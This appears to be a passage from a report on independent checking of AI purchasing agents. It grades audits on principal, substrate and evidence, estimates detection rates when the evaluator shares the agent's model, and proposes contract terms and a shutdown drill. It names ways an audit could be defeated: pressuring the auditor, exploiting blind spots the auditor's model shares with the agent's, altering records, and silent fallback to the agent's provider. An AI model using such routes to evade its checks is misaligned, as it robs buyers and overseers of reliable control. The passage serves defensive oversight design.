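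Staggering updates gives the buyer time to notice a fault. If A moves to a new version of M on Monday and B waits two weeks, B may catch mistakes that only the new version makes. This works for model versions and software packages, but not for a filter that the provider changes for all its customers at once.

If the buyer runs the evaluator on its own machines, no outside company can change the weights or shut down the server. But the buyer then has to operate, update and administer the evaluator, so its own staff can break it. The buyer is also limited to models whose weights are available, which rules out Claude and OpenAI's leading models.

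A fallback rule has to exclude the agent's provider at every point where software can reroute a request. If the evaluator's program blocks that provider but its gateway does not, the gateway may still send requests there when the evaluator's usual provider has an outage.

A program can make edits to old records detectable by calculating a checksum that covers each new record and all earlier ones, and regularly sending the latest checksum to an outside witness. If somebody later edits an old record, the checksum will no longer match the witness's copy. The checksum can't restore a deleted record, so the buyer also needs a copy of the records in an account that neither product's administrator can delete. Each record also needs a note of what it covers, because a checksum can be valid even if the record contains only half a contract.

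### Grading the separation

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: the principal (whoever controls the auditor), the substrate (the components whose failures a system inherits) and the evidence.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model and version, instructions, filters, tools and host | The agent's own account |
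| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or host | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | A different model family, maker and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor that a regulator or other third party appoints | No shared trained component, fixed-rule checks, a separate data path, and a lineage that others can verify | Records made inside attested hardware |

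The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this the weakest-link rule. They argue that someone who wants an undeserved pass could get it by pressuring the auditor, exploiting a blind spot that the auditor's model shares with the agent's, or altering the records. Any one of these is enough, so a high grade on one scale can't make up for a low grade on another.

The substrate grade can't exceed 1 if either side withholds its model's lineage. The correct grade could be 0, because both sides could be using the same model, so a buyer who can't get an answer should plan for 0.

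Suppose the buyer hires an outside testing firm to check A-Buyer 3, and the firm uses model M on the same host and with the same tools as the agent. The firm gets 2 for principal because it is a separate organisation that the buyer pays, and 2 for evidence because its records are signed and witnessed. It gets 0 for substrate, and its overall grade is also 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use their common-shock model of shared failures to estimate how such a firm would perform. The firm would catch 9.9% of the agent's misses, the same as any check that runs on the agent's own model, and would report about 8.9%, because they assume it reports 90% of what it catches. It would detect 90% of altered logs, because the witnessed checksums reveal them whichever model the firm uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an in-house team reports only 60% of what it catches, but a team with separate models, fixed-rule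 checks and attested records would still report at least 51.6% of each kind of fault in the study.

Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting these percentages as detection rates for real systems. If separate models are assumed to fail together more often, the in-house team's figure falls to 30.6%, still more than three times the outside firm's. If the firm kept its staff and contract and changed only its model and tools, its grade would rise from 0 to 2 and its lowest estimated rate from 8.9% to 45.8%.

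Ghanem and Al-Bander have reservations about comparing grades across the scales. Each scale puts its levels in order, but a 2 for principal isn't necessarily equivalent to a 2 for substrate. Splitting one level in two would change some overall grades even if the audits stayed the same. For example, an audit graded 1 for principal, 2 for substrate and 3 for evidence has its lowest grade for principal, but in their model its weakest point is the substrate, because the auditor reports 60% of what it catches but catches only 50.9%.

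The overall grade can therefore mislead. Audits with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the model's worst case. The in-house team has a grade of 1, so it fails the minimum of 2 that Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest on every scale for high-risk uses, although it outperforms an audit that just meets the minimum. They call these minimums placeholders and want auditors to publish all three grades. Averaging the grades would be worse, because across all 64 combinations the average overstated the protection in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

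### What the separation costs

A separate evaluator may be weaker than the agent's model, and it may reject good orders. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis showing that a check can make matters worse. Suppose 1,000 orders reach an evaluator, 50 of them bad, and it misses all 50 because it shares the agent's blind spots. If it also rejects 95 of the 950 good orders, the share of bad orders rises from 5% of the 1,000 submitted to 5.5% of the 905 approved.

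The models cost little to run. He and Yu's checks cost between about half a cent and 8 cents each, far below the $40 that a check was worth in the earlier example, and typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds. People's time costs more. If an evaluator wrongly rejects 3.1% of 1,000 good orders and somebody spends 15 minutes reviewing each rejection, the reviews take nearly eight hours.

Using a different provider for the evaluator also exposes the buyer's data to another company, which receives the same quotations, prices and contract terms as the agent's provider. He and Yu's system removes keys, internal addresses and other identifying details before it sends anything to an outside model. Similar filtering might remove the bank account number that a purchasing evaluator needs to check. All the reviewers in He and Yu's system also reach their models through the same filtering program, so a fault there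 could affect the whole panel even if the models differ. Better evidence usually requires keeping more records for longer, which can also expose data. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise protecting only the records on which a conclusion depends.

Each new provider also requires an account and a key that somebody could steal. Having two accounts roughly doubles the chance that at least one key leaks, although a thief with one key may reach only one product. The buyer loses this protection by storing both keys on the same machine.

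Behavior also varies between models and versions, so B has to adjust its instructions and repeat its tests for each one. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI* describes how the consultancy moved away from Cursor after a price change. Alternatives were available, but its developers still had to move their workflows and manage the disruption across several projects.

### One accountable provider or several

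Some buyers will reasonably prefer one provider with strong controls. They negotiate one contract and call one company when something breaks, and that company can't blame a second supplier. A security team can inspect one system more thoroughly than two. A small company that splits its spending between two providers may have less influence over either, and may never test the second one.

But good controls don't protect a buyer from the provider's own decisions, or from a government order like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5. They also don't stop a model from misreading the same clause as both agent and evaluator. The provider may believe its evaluator is sound because its tests have the same gaps as its training.

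A buyer can often combine the two approaches. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry each sell models from several makers, so the buyer could run the agent and the evaluator on different makers' models under one cloud contract. Ghanem and Al-Bander's substrate grade of 2 allows a shared cloud, as long as the tools are also separate. A cloud outage would stop both products, but this does little harm if the agent can't place orders without approval.

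For most small buyers, this arrangement is probably the best value when combined with a few fixed rules and a copy of the records held elsewhere. A second cloud is worth its cost when orders can't wait or the buyer needs to check past orders during an outage. American bank regulators are also moving towards matching precautions to the risk. In September 2026 they proposed new guidance on suppliers that focuses on the size and likelihood of harm, because banks had come to treat the 2023 guidance as a checklist, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

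### Dependencies that remain

Even a careful buyer can't separate everything. Many models run on NVIDIA processors, so a faulty driver could affect two otherwise unrelated hosts. Google and Amazon make their own processors, but using those means depending more on two of the few large cloud providers. Overlap in training data is even harder to avoid, because developers rarely publish all of their data. When *The Oracle's Fingerprint* excluded forecasting questions whose answers the models might already have seen, the average correlation between the models' errors was still 0.78.

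The buyer should record what remains. For banks, a recent framework from the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, is a useful model. It covers AI under the name "Super Intelligence" and includes sections on suppliers, resilience, testing and independent challenge. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that it envisages an inventory linking each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. To such an inventory, the buyer could add an entry for each dependency that it can't remove. This one is for the building that host K won't identify:

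| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dependency | K's building, which H may also use |
| Status | K knows the answer and withholds it |
| If it fails | The agent and all checks stop |
| Why the buyer accepts it | Most orders can wait a day |
| What limits the harm | The agent can't order without approval, and staff can place urgent orders by phone |
| Who reviews it, and when | The head of purchasing, every six months and after any outage at H or K |

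The fourth field matters most, because it forces somebody to give a reason. If nobody can, the buyer should look for another host.

### Contract terms

The OCC's framework is for examiners and creates no new duties for banks. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four example risk tiers, based on a system's possible effects and its autonomy. A bank's purchasing agent that spends money without supervision would probably belong in the highest tier, even if it used a simple model. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when a model update or a third party can change its behaviour.

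A buyer can therefore ask for a contract that allows repeated testing. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* recommends a minimum notice period before a model or version changes, access to a test copy, and the right to delay the change if the risk is unacceptable. For B-Check 2, the buyer could add these terms:

- B names every model, host and gateway it uses, including fallbacks, and gives notice before adding one.
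- B never sends a check to the agent's provider, even during an outage.
- B delivers a copy of its verdicts each day to an account that the buyer controls and A can't reach.
- B takes part in a planned shutdown twice a year.

B can promise only what its own suppliers allow. If Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, B can't promise its customers a year's notice. A right to delay a change also does little once the old model is gone, so the contract should let the buyer leave without penalty if the replacement fails the buyer's tests.

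Small buyers may not get these terms. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* quotes American regulators as saying that a few large companies supply much of the software small banks depend on, which limits those banks' negotiating power. Such buyers can still choose a product that already works this way, or add their own fixed rules between the agent and the supplier.

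### A planned shutdown

Bank regulators have begun asking how banks would shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A buyer with a separate evaluator can also use a shutdown drill to see which checks keep running, since a contract doesn't show whether the separation works.

Suppose B now sends every check to N on K, and the agent needs an approval before it can order. The buyer picks a quiet hour and prepares test orders, some with known faults, that can't reach a real supplier. It saves some of the agent's proposals beforehand so the evaluator has something to judge when the agent is down. Then A, B and the buyer cut off one service at a time.

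| What they cut off | What should happen | What would reveal a hidden link |
|---|---|---|
| Access to H | The agent stops, and the evaluator judges the saved proposals | Verdicts stop or become much slower |
| Access to K | The evaluator stops, and the agent holds its orders | Orders go out, or verdicts arrive from H |
| The agent's administrator account | The evaluator keeps working and keeps its records | The evaluator can't log in or read the supplier register |
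| The main log account | The second copy receives every record | Some test orders are missing from it |

The buyer should check which host produced each verdict as well as whether a verdict arrived. If K is cut off and B-Check 2 still answers promptly, the drill may look like a success when the evaluator has moved to the agent's provider. The known faults matter because a backup model might answer every request and approve everything. When the hour is over, the buyer should time each product's recovery and confirm that nobody has left a temporary permission in place.

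Cutting off access to H doesn't reproduce a real failure at H. H's machines keep running, so the drill can't reveal that K is in the same building, and H's other customers don't all move to K at once. Real outages can provide some of the missing evidence. Whenever H reports one, the buyer can look in B's records for the same hours to see whether checks on K also slowed down or failed.
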